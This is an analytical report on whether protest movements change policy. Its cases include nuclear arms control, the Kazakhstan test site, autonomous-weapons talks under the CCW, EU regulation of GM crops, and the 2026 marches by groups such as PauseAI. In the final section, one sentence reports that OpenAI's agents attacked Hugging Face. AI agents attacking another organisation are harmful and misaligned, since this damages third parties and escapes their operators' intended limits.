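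Yet protest may have shaped the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed. In November 1981, a month after huge rallies in Western Europe, Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles there if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some officials who backed the offer expected the Soviet government to refuse, and at first it did. Reagan's government had made the offer partly to calm European voters, and its basic terms became the core of the treaty after Gorbachev eventually accepted them.

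Evangelista adds that scientists and doctors on both sides helped persuade Gorbachev. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, the group that had petitioned against CFCs, installed earthquake detectors near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk with Soviet scientists' approval. American officials then found it harder to claim that the Soviet Union would never accept monitors on its territory.

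The nuclear agreements of this period have not lasted as well as the test ban. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, expired in 2009, and its successor expired in February 2026.

### Kazakhstan's test site and its warheads

Soviet scientists carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. After radioactive gas escaped from an underground test in February 1989, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov used a television appearance to call a protest meeting. His movement took the name Nevada-Semipalatinsk in solidarity with opponents of American testing in Nevada. Suleimenov led the writers' union and was standing for the Soviet legislature, which gave him a platform few protesters had.

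According to Harrison, the movement forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. No test took place after October 1989. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site in August 1991, days after a failed coup had weakened the government in Moscow, and later acknowledged that the protests had been key.

The protesters had less to do with the removal of Kazakhstan's nuclear warheads. The country inherited more than 1,000 of them when the Soviet Union broke up, and in 1992 Nazarbayev suggested keeping them for a time, citing fear of Russia and the difficulty of dismantling them. American and Soviet experts had meanwhile persuaded two US senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to create the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which paid for disarmament and provided technical help. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995.

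Ukraine and Belarus also gave up their Soviet warheads, without a movement quite like Suleimenov's. This suggests that Kazakhstan would probably have done so anyway, although the comparison is imperfect because the Chernobyl disaster had turned many people in both countries against nuclear technology. Kazakhstan would also have struggled to use the missiles, because Moscow kept control of the launch systems. The protesters almost certainly had more influence on the closure of the test site than on the decision to give up the warheads.

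### Harrison's estimates

Harrison tried to estimate a numerical range for how much protest changed the outcome in each case. The table includes Sweden, which could have built a nuclear weapon by the late 1950s but abandoned its programme in 1968. It also includes several cases that don't involve nuclear weapons.

| Outcome | Estimated influence of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reagan's move towards a freeze | 20–40 |
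| Nuclear treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Britain adopts stricter emissions targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
| European governments stop approving genetically modified crops in the late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Governments ban some uses of CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Governments tighten the international CFC rules from 1990 | 1–10 |

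These ranges are Harrison's own judgements after two to five hours of reading on each case, and Harrison asked readers with more expertise to correct them. Harrison calls them confidence intervals, but that term normally means a range calculated from data. They are also weak evidence about protest in general, because Harrison picked cases where protest might have made a difference.

The ranges are still useful for checking whether an argument holds together. Suppose protest affected the treaties only by changing Reagan's position. Its influence on the treaties would then equal its influence on Reagan multiplied by the amount his change of position raised the chance of a treaty. Taking the middle of each range:

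0.30 × 0.33 ≈ 0.10

Harrison's figures imply that Reagan's change made the treaties about 33 percentage points more likely. If Gorbachev would have reached a deal with almost any president, that number would be lower, and so would the estimate of protest's influence on the treaties. The estimate of protest's influence would be higher if protest also influenced Gorbachev.

### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

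An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person selects its targets and decides to attack, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

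Activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. About 180 non-governmental organisations belonged to it by 2021, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The coalition wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. More than 1,000 AI researchers called for a ban in a 2015 letter. In a 2018 Ipsos poll, 61% of adults across 26 countries opposed the use of such weapons.

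Governments began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. Those talks might have started without the campaign, because a UN human rights investigator also called for a halt to development in 2013. The CCW looked like a promising forum because its members had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army used them in war.

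But the CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing a majority from opening treaty negotiations that year. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which received little support. In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" by 2026, again by consensus. The coalition complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this ruled out real progress for three years. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross had just asked for a finished treaty by 2026.

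In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution created no legal duties, so governments could vote for it without committing themselves to a treaty.

Support shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. The figures below come from the coalition's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and its briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, and Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

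| What governments did by November 2026 | How many |
|---|---|
| Supported that autumn's General Assembly resolution | 163 |
| Said they wanted a legally binding instrument | 130 |
| Said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft | More than 70 |
| Joined Ireland's call for negotiations in 2027 with a fixed timetable | 50 |
| Formally proposed that the CCW open negotiations | 7 |

### The talks of November 2026

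The experts finished their report on 4 September 2026, but according to RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike.

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do next. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the proposal weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

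Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegates had put all the plan's main parts in square brackets, the mark for disputed text. On Friday night the majority gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still included a call for members to "negotiate" and references to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of this wording, and by 3:30 it was gone. Under the final text, members are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and that instrument may have no legal force.

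Russia did the most to block progress in the talks. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation had acted in bad faith while the Americans looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. The American government still resisted a binding treaty. China, Iran and Ukraine were among the countries that supported, or said they were open to, a new protocol.

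The positions of France and Germany are less clear. Antena 3 lists both among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but Bot Mutiny reports that they had joined Ireland's call for treaty negotiations a month earlier. Both outlets were relaying the Guardian's reporting. The two countries may have changed their minds or signed a statement they did not intend to defend, or one of the reports may be wrong.

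### Why a majority has not been enough

The consensus rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the treaty's supporters had a way round it. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a negotiating conference must take place if a majority of members, currently at least 65, agree to one. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 members that were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, only one more than the minimum, and some of them might not be willing to defy Russia and the United States. The conference might also have to work by consensus, since the CCW requires members to adopt new protocols in the same way as the original treaty.

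Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that governments can agree a treaty in 15 months. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either of those bans, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Members can also leave when they feel threatened, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did with the landmine treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine.

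A treaty without the largest powers would still bind the countries that joined, including some that might otherwise build or buy autonomous weapons. It could also embarrass governments that stayed out. The majority's concessions in Geneva suggest that many of its members valued these benefits less than keeping Russia and the United States in the negotiations.

Kennedy and Khrushchev had reasons to accept the test ban that do not apply to autonomous weapons. Fallout landed on their own citizens, while autonomous weapons mostly endanger soldiers and civilians in war zones. Both leaders could keep developing nuclear weapons through underground tests. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would take away weapons that armies want to use now, though it would let them keep systems that shoot down missiles. Each side could also detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, but an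 inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it needs a person's approval to fire, and its owner can change that with a software update. Even a government that wanted limits would therefore have reason to doubt that its rivals were complying.

The campaign also has little leverage over the governments that matter most, and has been most successful with governments that had few autonomous weapons to give up. In 1982 opponents of nuclear weapons could threaten seats in the House of Representatives. Nobody has organised a rally against autonomous weapons comparable to the one that year, and there is little sign that American voters choose candidates on the issue. Russians who protest against military policy risk prison.

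The remaining option is to persuade national leaders, as Evangelista describes Soviet scientists doing. The head of Russia's delegation in Geneva reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, so better arguments in Geneva would probably have changed nothing. The United States said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons when they met that same week. An agreement between those two governments would not need the consent of the other CCW members. In 1963, three governments agreed on the text of the test ban in Moscow in less than two weeks, and more than 100 countries joined them later.

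## Genetically modified crops in Europe

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops could succeed without a treaty because the companies that developed the crops needed European governments to approve them and European supermarkets to sell the food. Between 1996 and 1999, campaigners helped turn many of these governments and supermarkets against GM crops. Although no GM crop had caused a disaster, the EU approved almost no new ones for about five years, and its farmers still grow very few.

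A GM crop is a plant with DNA that scientists have altered in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Most early varieties tolerated a weedkiller or produced a substance that killed insects.

### Little public interest before 1996

Scientists produced the first GM plant by 1982. Germany's Green Party and Britain's Green Alliance questioned the technology's safety during the 1980s, but most Europeans did not know what it was. *The interplay between societal concerns and the regulatory frame on GM crops* (Devos, Reheul and colleagues, 2006) reports that the European Parliament called for a ban on releasing GM organisms until Europe had binding rules. The EU adopted two laws in 1990, one for laboratories and one for releases into the environment. The second required companies to get approval before selling a GM crop.

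EU approval for GM products was not hard to get between October 1991 and October 1998. According to FoodNavigator's *EU* (2005), the EU approved 18 in that period, and only Denmark, Greece and Austria consistently opposed them. Until 1996, mostly officials and experts made the rules, with little outside pressure.

### Three events in 1996 and 1997

In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe.

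The next month the EU approved a Monsanto soybean that tolerated weedkiller. American exporters mixed it with ordinary soybeans, and the approval did not require a label, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it. That year, campaign groups blockaded ships carrying GM soybeans and maize because suppliers would not separate them from ordinary crops. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly.

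BSE had just shown that official assurances about food could be wrong, and Dolly made it easier to believe that scientists were interfering with nature, though neither involved GM crops. The soybeans gave people a more direct grievance, because nobody had asked them whether they wanted to eat GM food and they had no way to refuse it.

Harrison, who spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and surveyed six historians, thinks these events were crucial in combination with activism. Newspapers wrote about GM food more often and more critically, and opposition rose in nearly every EU country. These are three of the larger increases:

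| Country | Opposed in 1996 | Opposed in 1999 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% | 30 |
| France | 46% | 65% | 19 |
| Britain | 33% | 51% | 18 |

The surveys cannot separate the campaigners' influence from the effect of BSE, because campaign groups stepped up their protests in the same period. Opposition also varied between countries. Rowe and Watermeyer's review of surveys on attitudes to GM food found that Spanish respondents were often more supportive than others, perhaps because Spain grew GM crops.

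Harrison found no protest against GM crops in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Campaigners still got journalists' attention by occupying Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes and by protesting naked at a World Food Summit.

### Supermarkets and their own brands

Monsanto sold seed to farmers, so shoppers could not boycott it directly. Campaigners focused on supermarkets instead. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets and ran media campaigns, and a network of "trolley watchers" targeted shops that stocked GM food.

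Supermarkets were vulnerable because they were selling more and more food under their own names, as Levidow and Bijman (2002) explain in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry*. A scare over one of these products can put shoppers off everything else with the supermarket's name on it. The supermarkets also had little to lose by giving in, because the early GM crops were useful to farmers but offered shoppers no noticeable benefit, and non-GM soybeans were still available.

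The British chain Iceland abandoned GM ingredients in March 1998. By the end of 1999, every British supermarket chain had promised to keep them out of its own-brand products. A GM tomato paste sold in Britain since February 1996 disappeared from shelves in June 1999, when its retailer made the same promise.

Labelling was a major reason food companies dropped GM ingredients. In mid-1999 the largest Dutch chains, Albert Heijn and Laurus, asked their own-brand suppliers to label any GM ingredient, and most suppliers changed their recipes to avoid the label. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Carrefour and supermarket chains from four other countries also formed a consortium to buy non-GM grain. Common rules let them share suppliers and avoid competing over whose food was most strictly GM-free. French-owned chains then applied their non-GM policy in Spain, which grew more GM maize than any other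 European country.

Food manufacturers followed, though some kept the option of reversing their decisions. Nestlé excluded GM ingredients in countries where the public demanded it but did not say which countries those were. Unilever stopped using them in its European products in 2000 but continued its research on genetic modification.

The campaign's largest gap was animal feed. Animals eat most of the world's soybeans and maize, and few supermarkets could guarantee that their meat came from animals raised on non-GM feed. The campaign drove GM ingredients from the shelves, but their producers kept a large European market in feed.

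Schurman and Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food*, argue that activists exploited openings created by the biotechnology industry's own organisation and culture, a version of the industry opportunity structure described earlier. In the late 1990s some of the largest companies reduced their investment in agriculture or sold their farm divisions. According to FoodAnthropology's review of the book, they also conclude that events might have gone differently if the companies had been less arrogant and more willing to change their products. If so, the campaigners succeeded partly because of the companies' mistakes.

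### National bans and the June 1999 declaration

Governments began to act before supermarkets did. The 1990 law allowed a member state to provisionally restrict an approved crop on its own territory, and several did so from 1997 onward. Pressure on supermarkets therefore cannot have started the political shift, although it showed ministers that shoppers disliked GM food enough for companies to give it up.

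Campaigners also had allies in office among the Greens and some Christian Democrats. The coalition outside government included consumer groups, religious groups and farmers, so ministers could not dismiss opposition to the crops as a concern of environmentalists alone.

In June 1999 a group of environment ministers declared that they would accept no new GM crops until the EU had revised its rules. Devos and colleagues list Austria, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. Harrison counts five countries, probably because Austria signed a separate statement. Five were enough. Approving a disputed crop took 62 of the 87 votes that governments held in the Council of the EU, and larger countries had more votes. France and Italy had 10 each, Greece 5, Denmark 3 and Luxembourg 2:

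87 − (10 + 10 + 5 + 3 + 2) = 57

The other ten countries together were 5 votes short of a qualified majority. Campaigners had to persuade only enough of Europe's governments to form a blocking minority.

The veto was partly political, because the law allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to approve a crop itself if governments could not agree. It had done so with a GM maize in January 1997. After June 1999 it held back, perhaps because governments that lost the vote could still ban the crop at home. The EU never passed a law to stop approvals, so historians call this a de facto moratorium. Lieberman and Gray (2006) question even the term "moratorium" in *The so-called ‘moratorium’ on the licensing of new genetically modified (GM) products*, subtitled "a study in ambiguity".

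The moratorium also had exceptions. Companies could use a simplified procedure to sell processed foods that were equivalent to existing ones, and oils from three types of GM oilseed rape and two types of GM cotton reached the market this way between November 1999 and December 2002. Harrison dates the end of the moratorium to 2002, when stricter rules took effect, while Devos and colleagues date it to 2004, when the EU again approved a GM maize for food.

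### Stricter rules and fewer field trials

The new rules outlasted the moratorium. From October 2002, companies had to consider indirect and long-term environmental effects and monitor each crop after it went on sale. Governments had to consult the public before approving a crop and to record where farmers grew it.

Labelling changed more gradually. In 1998 the EU required labels on foods made from two approved crops, Monsanto's soybean and a GM maize, but only if tests could detect the altered DNA or the protein it produced. By then supermarkets had started tracing ingredients through their supply chains, so they could identify GM oil that no test could detect. In 2003 the EU also adopted tracing, and required labels on food and feed made from GM crops even if no altered DNA or protein remained. Meat and milk from animals that had eaten GM feed still needed no label. The law applied to everyone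 who sold food in the EU, including American exporters, whereas the supermarkets' promises had covered only their own brands.

Companies had come to support common EU rules, even strict ones, because bans differed from country to country. Devos and colleagues conclude that European law would have developed differently without public opposition. This is plausible, but a government frightened by BSE might have tightened food rules anyway. Harrison attributes 30 to 50 percentage points to protest, which allows for a large effect from other causes such as BSE.

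Some activists also destroyed crops. In July 1999, 30 Greenpeace activists used bolt cutters to get into a six-acre GM trial in England, according to *We stand in the Luddite legacy*, which catalogues British protests between 1996 and 2016. Farmers and researchers then had to pay for security, which cost an extra £180,000 at one British wheat trial. The number of European field trials fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, partly because of sabotage and partly because companies had less reason to test crops they could not expect to sell. Many companies moved their research to other parts of the world.

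### Why the same crops spread in the United States

American farmers adopted GM soybeans and maize quickly, and by 2018 they were growing more than 70 million hectares of GM crops a year, while European farmers grew about 100,000. Activists had campaigned in both places, so activism alone cannot explain the difference.

European law regulated GM crops because of how scientists made them, while American regulators mostly asked whether the finished plant posed a new risk. American campaigners therefore had no separate approval law to tighten and no equivalent of the five European governments that could block approvals. Harrison cites research on lobbying in which companies and citizen groups each succeeded about 60% of the time in Europe, while in the United States companies succeeded 89% of the time and citizen groups 40%.

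American shoppers also had less reason to object. They had not recently lived through the BSE crisis, and Pew Charitable Trusts found that most did not realise how much GM food they were already eating. American farmers had begun to profit from the crops before opposition grew, whereas European farmers planted them only from 1998 and had little to defend. Because the two places differed in so many ways, the comparison cannot show how much any one difference mattered.

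The US government took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in 2003 to try to reopen the European market. An American industry group quoted in The Scientist's *Trade dispute over GMOs reignites* put the cost to US farmers at more than $1 billion. *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* (Skogstad, 2011) describes the EU's defence that GM products were new and so not equivalent to ordinary ones. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay, but the EU had already restarted approvals, and it kept its labelling rules.

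European resistance had some effect in America too. Monsanto gave up selling GM potatoes and wheat there because food companies, restaurants and eventually farmers feared a backlash.

### Whether the campaigners were right

A campaign can succeed even if its factual claims are wrong. Pew Charitable Trusts noted that the EU stopped approving GM crops despite a general scientific consensus that they were safe. Harrison agrees that Europe over-regulated them.

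Some of the evidence that alarmed the public proved weak. In 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, but the Royal Society reviewed the work and judged it flawed. In 1999 researchers reported that pollen from insect-resistant maize could harm the larvae of monarch butterflies, but later field studies found little danger to the species.

GM crops also faced a stricter test than conventionally bred ones. A weedkiller-tolerant plant bred by conventional methods could have the same effect on wildlife as a GM plant without going through the same assessment. British trials found that switching from one conventional crop to another could affect wild plants and animals more than switching to a GM version of the same crop.

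The campaigners had better arguments about how regulators reached their decisions. Companies could avoid a full risk assessment if they showed that a GM food was "substantially equivalent" to an ordinary one, but the rules set no standard for how similar it had to be. Many people also objected for reasons that safety tests could not settle, such as who would control the seed supply or whether the crops were useful. People may want to avoid GM food even if it is safe, so the case for labels does not depend on its being dangerous. Blocking approvals is harder to justify if the food is safe, because it takes the choice away from people who would have bought it.

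### Gene editing and the 2026 law

Newer methods, known as gene editing, let scientists change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the existing GM law, so the campaigners' victory also covered a technology that had barely existed when they won it.

The Commission proposed looser rules in July 2023. The official reasons include food security and less dependence on other countries, according to era.gv.at's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026). Seed Today's *European Parliament clears path for new genomic techniques regulation* reports that the European Parliament approved the law on 17 June 2026 after attempts to amend or reject it failed. The European Commission says the law will apply from 17 July 2028.

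The law divides the plants into two categories, which the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | Those with larger or more complex changes |
| Before sale | Officials check that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and approval |
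| Labels | On seed, not on food | On seed and food |
| Can a country ban cultivation? | No | Yes |
| Allowed in organic farming? | No | No |

A plant that tolerates weedkiller or makes a known insecticide cannot be in Category 1. Those were the main traits of the crops that campaigners fought in the 1990s. The older GM crops also remain under the strict rules. GMWatch, a campaign group, concedes in *Review 606* (2026) that the industry has won looser rules for new methods, but adds that the industry has not managed to remove the restrictions on existing GM crops.

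The politics of the food industry have changed more than the law has. In 1999 supermarkets and manufacturers were the campaigners' most useful targets. In FoodDrinkEurope's *Joint statement* (2026), a coalition of 30 organisations from across the food supply chain welcomed the new rules. Many scientists also supported the rules. ResearchConnect's *EU Adopts New Framework for Plants Developed with Genomic Techniques* quotes the head of a German scientific commission as saying that gene-edited plants pose no specific risks. Campaign groups called the law backdoor deregulation, according to AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026), but few powerful companies sided with them this time.

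Opponents of the EU's new GMO rules have turned to the courts. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* (2026) reports that the Slovak government and a group of organic breeders have each brought a case. In England, where ministers had already loosened the rules, the group Beyond GM won a High Court judgment in July 2026. The Ecologist's *Gene editing regulations ruled unlawful* explains that officials had repeatedly given the responsible minister wrong advice about his legal powers. The ruling did not find gene-edited food unsafe, and the judge left the remedy to a hearing in November, as Case (2026) reports in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*.

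The rules that replaced the moratorium of about five years have lasted more than 20, partly because they covered a broad class of methods, so the industry needed a new law to escape them. A rule on AI that names one training method, or sets a threshold in computing power, could become outdated much sooner, even if no one repeals it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Harrison concluded in 2023 that the campaign against GM crops gave opponents of advanced AI some grounds for optimism. But Harrison spent only about 10 hours on the AI side of the comparison and was less confident in it.

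The most obvious difference between GM crops and AI is consumer benefit. People tend to accept genetic technology when they gain from it, and Sentience Institute finds that support for medical biotechnology consistently exceeds support for GM food. Many people use AI directly and would notice if it disappeared. Harrison replies that a limit on training future models would not take away existing ones. That makes a pause easier to defend than a ban on use, although customers who expect better models every few months may still feel they are losing something.

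States also competed less over GM crops than they do over AI. The United States wanted to sell Europe its grain, but no European government believed its security depended on growing GM maize, and Europe could restrict sales in its own market without anyone else's agreement. Even so, when the EU loosened its rules in 2026, it justified the change partly by the need to compete and depend less on others. Those arguments took decades to succeed in the case of crops, but governments already use stronger versions of them against restraint on AI.

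AI has no close equivalent of the supermarket. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google come closest, but they own stakes in Anthropic, while supermarkets had none in Monsanto. Campaigners may do better with companies whose customers dislike a particular use of AI, such as a publisher that could promise to use only human illustrators. Such promises would keep AI out of some products, just as supermarkets kept GM ingredients out of theirs, but developers could keep training larger models for everyone else.

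Campaigners against GM crops recruited businesses larger than Monsanto by turning food companies against GM ingredients. Monsanto was worth more than $25 billion in the late 1990s, or about $47 billion in 2023 money, and worldwide sales of GM seed were only $2.3 billion in 1999. It was rich compared with Friends of the Earth but small compared with the food companies that used its products. In contrast, Anthropic alone was worth about $2 trillion when it listed its shares, roughly 40 times as much as Monsanto after inflation, and the few larger companies are mostly its investors, suppliers or competitors.

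National vetoes have weakened too. In 1999 five governments could hold up a crop for the whole EU, but Harrison notes that under the AI Act member states generally cannot set stricter rules for the most capable models. A government that wanted to stop one would have to persuade the Commission or use another law, as Italy did in 2023 when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT on privacy grounds.

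## Marches, disruption and boycotts aimed at AI companies

Campaigners against AI have found no equivalent of the supermarkets that stopped selling GM food, so many protest outside AI developers' offices. Their groups grew quickly in 2026, but their marches stayed small, and it is hard to find a decision at a frontier developer that the campaigners clearly changed.

### How protests and boycotts can hurt a company

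A company may give in to protesters because it is losing customers, bad publicity is damaging its reputation, or skilled people no longer want to work there. Protesters can also target a company to attract press coverage, hoping politicians will act even if its managers do not. Researchers have mostly studied reputation and share prices, which are easier to measure than recruitment.

In 2007 Brayden King and Sarah Soule, who study how social movements affect organisations, tested whether protests worry investors. They collected 342 protests against publicly traded companies that the New York Times had reported between 1962 and 1990. For each company, they estimated how its share price had moved with the market over the previous 239 days. They then calculated:

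abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

Suppose a share normally moves in step with the market. If it falls by 0.2% on a day when the market rises by 0.5%, its abnormal return is −0.7 percentage points. King and Soule added up these daily figures from 20 days before each protest to 5 days after, because investors often hear about a protest in advance.

Share prices did about 1% worse than expected on average. But some companies had also announced acquisitions, layoffs or other important news in the same weeks. Without those cases, the average shortfall was 0.4%, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

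The subject of the protest made more difference. Returns were about 4 percentage points lower when protesters raised labour issues and about 5.5 points lower when they raised consumer issues. Neither a larger crowd nor a boycott measurably lowered returns further. Returns fell more when newspaper reports were longer. They fell less for companies that had already received a lot of press coverage, perhaps because the protesters told investors little that was new.

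These results are discouraging for people who march against AI, because the marchers warn about human extinction rather than wages or faulty products, and newspapers already covered OpenAI and Anthropic constantly. Neither company had publicly traded shares for most of 2026, either.

Boycotts sometimes win concessions. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a great deal of media attention, and attention had a larger effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* reports that this research found 53 concessions from 144 companies, or 37%.

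The success rate was lower in a later analysis of 133 boycotts from the same period, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011). About 25% of those boycotts produced a concession, according to Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Both samples leave out boycotts that no national newspaper reported on, so a new boycott's chances are probably lower than either figure.

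Sales had little to do with these successes. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King said that the typical boycott hardly affects revenue, because shoppers tend to stick to their habits and the people boycotting may never have bought the product. Animal rights activists who boycott KFC, for example, were unlikely to be eating there. Investors still reacted. According to the Kellogg School, share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement of a boycott and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. Widely admired companies attracted more than four times as much coverage as companies missing from a ranking of corporate reputations, which gave them a reason to settle early.

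A boycott's chance of success also depends on what the campaigners ask for. In 2001 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that he said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced plans to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. A carmaker could afford these concessions. But a frontier developer that stopped training new models would give up what its investors are paying for, so the success rate of past boycotts is little help in predicting whether one would agree to stop.

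Share price changes over a few weeks also don't capture slow effects. In 2011 activist shareholders asked McDonald's to replace its foam cups. They lost the vote, but the company began using paper cups in its US restaurants within two years, as Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* recounts. AI campaigners who get no answer this year may still have influenced a debate among managers, although they would struggle to prove it.

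### The groups and their demands

Five groups appear most often in reports of campaigns against the leading AI companies. They disagree about what to demand and whether to break the law.

| Group | Main demand | Main tactics |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems | Lawful protests, meetings with politicians |
| Stop AI | A ban on developing artificial general intelligence | Blockades, interrupting events |
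| Pull the Plug | Legally binding citizens' assemblies on how AI should develop | Marches, disrupting industry events |
| Stop the AI Race | An international agreement to halt the training of more powerful models | Marches between company offices |
| ControlAI | Stronger safeguards on advanced AI | Lobbying legislators, advertising |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, normally chosen by lottery, who study a question and decide what to recommend.

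PauseAI is the oldest of the protest groups. The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. Stop AI broke away in 2024. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI says its leaders had refused to let Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter take part in illegal direct action, so the two men started a group that allowed it. Techdirt reports that Stop AI modelled itself on the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion.

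Pull the Plug also has roots in the climate movement. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Extinction Rebellion. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, leads Stop the AI Race. He proposes letting people keep using existing models and moving researchers from building more capable systems to safety work and narrower applications.

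ControlAI is the most professional of the five and the closest to elite-led reform. It holds no demonstrations, though it once flew a blimp over the AI summit at Bletchley Park. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports ControlAI's claim that more than 100 British parliamentarians support its calls for stronger safeguards.

### Turnout and membership in 2026

On 28 February 2026, protesters marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Around 300 people were there at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, while Pull the Plug claimed 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. PauseAI (2026), which organised the march with Pull the Plug and others, called it the largest protest yet specifically about AI. A PauseAI protest in London the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people.

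In San Francisco, Stop the AI Race brought dozens of people to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March, according to Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026). A second march in July drew more than 200, as Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports. A September march from OpenAI's headquarters to city hall drew only dozens, according to the Romanian news site Mediafax, but it took place on a Thursday, when many people would have been at work.

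Students in Prague hoped at least 500 people would turn out on 31 August, but a few dozen at most did, according to Lupa.cz's *Musíme omezit nové algoritmy, výrobu čipů a regulovat výpočetní výkon*. An earlier event there had drawn eight. In London, PauseAI's British branch drew hundreds to another march later in the year, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

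These numbers are very low compared with those of protests that researchers have studied. About 9 million people live in London, so the February march drew roughly 0.003% of them. The average Tea Party rally in 2009 drew a share of its county's population about 50 times as large. But even a small march can introduce people who go on to organise together, as happened at the Tea Party rallies.

The best membership figures come from a Guardian article of October 2026, which reported that Pull the Plug had about 300 members, mostly aged between 20 and 40, and that PauseAI had groups in 17 countries. The Argentine website Formosa Deportiva reposted the article, and Srednja.hr's Croatian summary, *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, credits the same figures to the Guardian.

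PauseAI's recruitment rose after alarming news about AI. About 100 people a week signed up as volunteers after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, twice as many as before. In the September week when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, 681 signed up. These are PauseAI's own figures, and people who sign up may never attend a meeting. As in West Germany after Chernobyl, it probably helped that a campaign already existed. Someone alarmed by Coxon's warning in 2026 could find a PauseAI group to join, which would have been much harder three years earlier.

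### Hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

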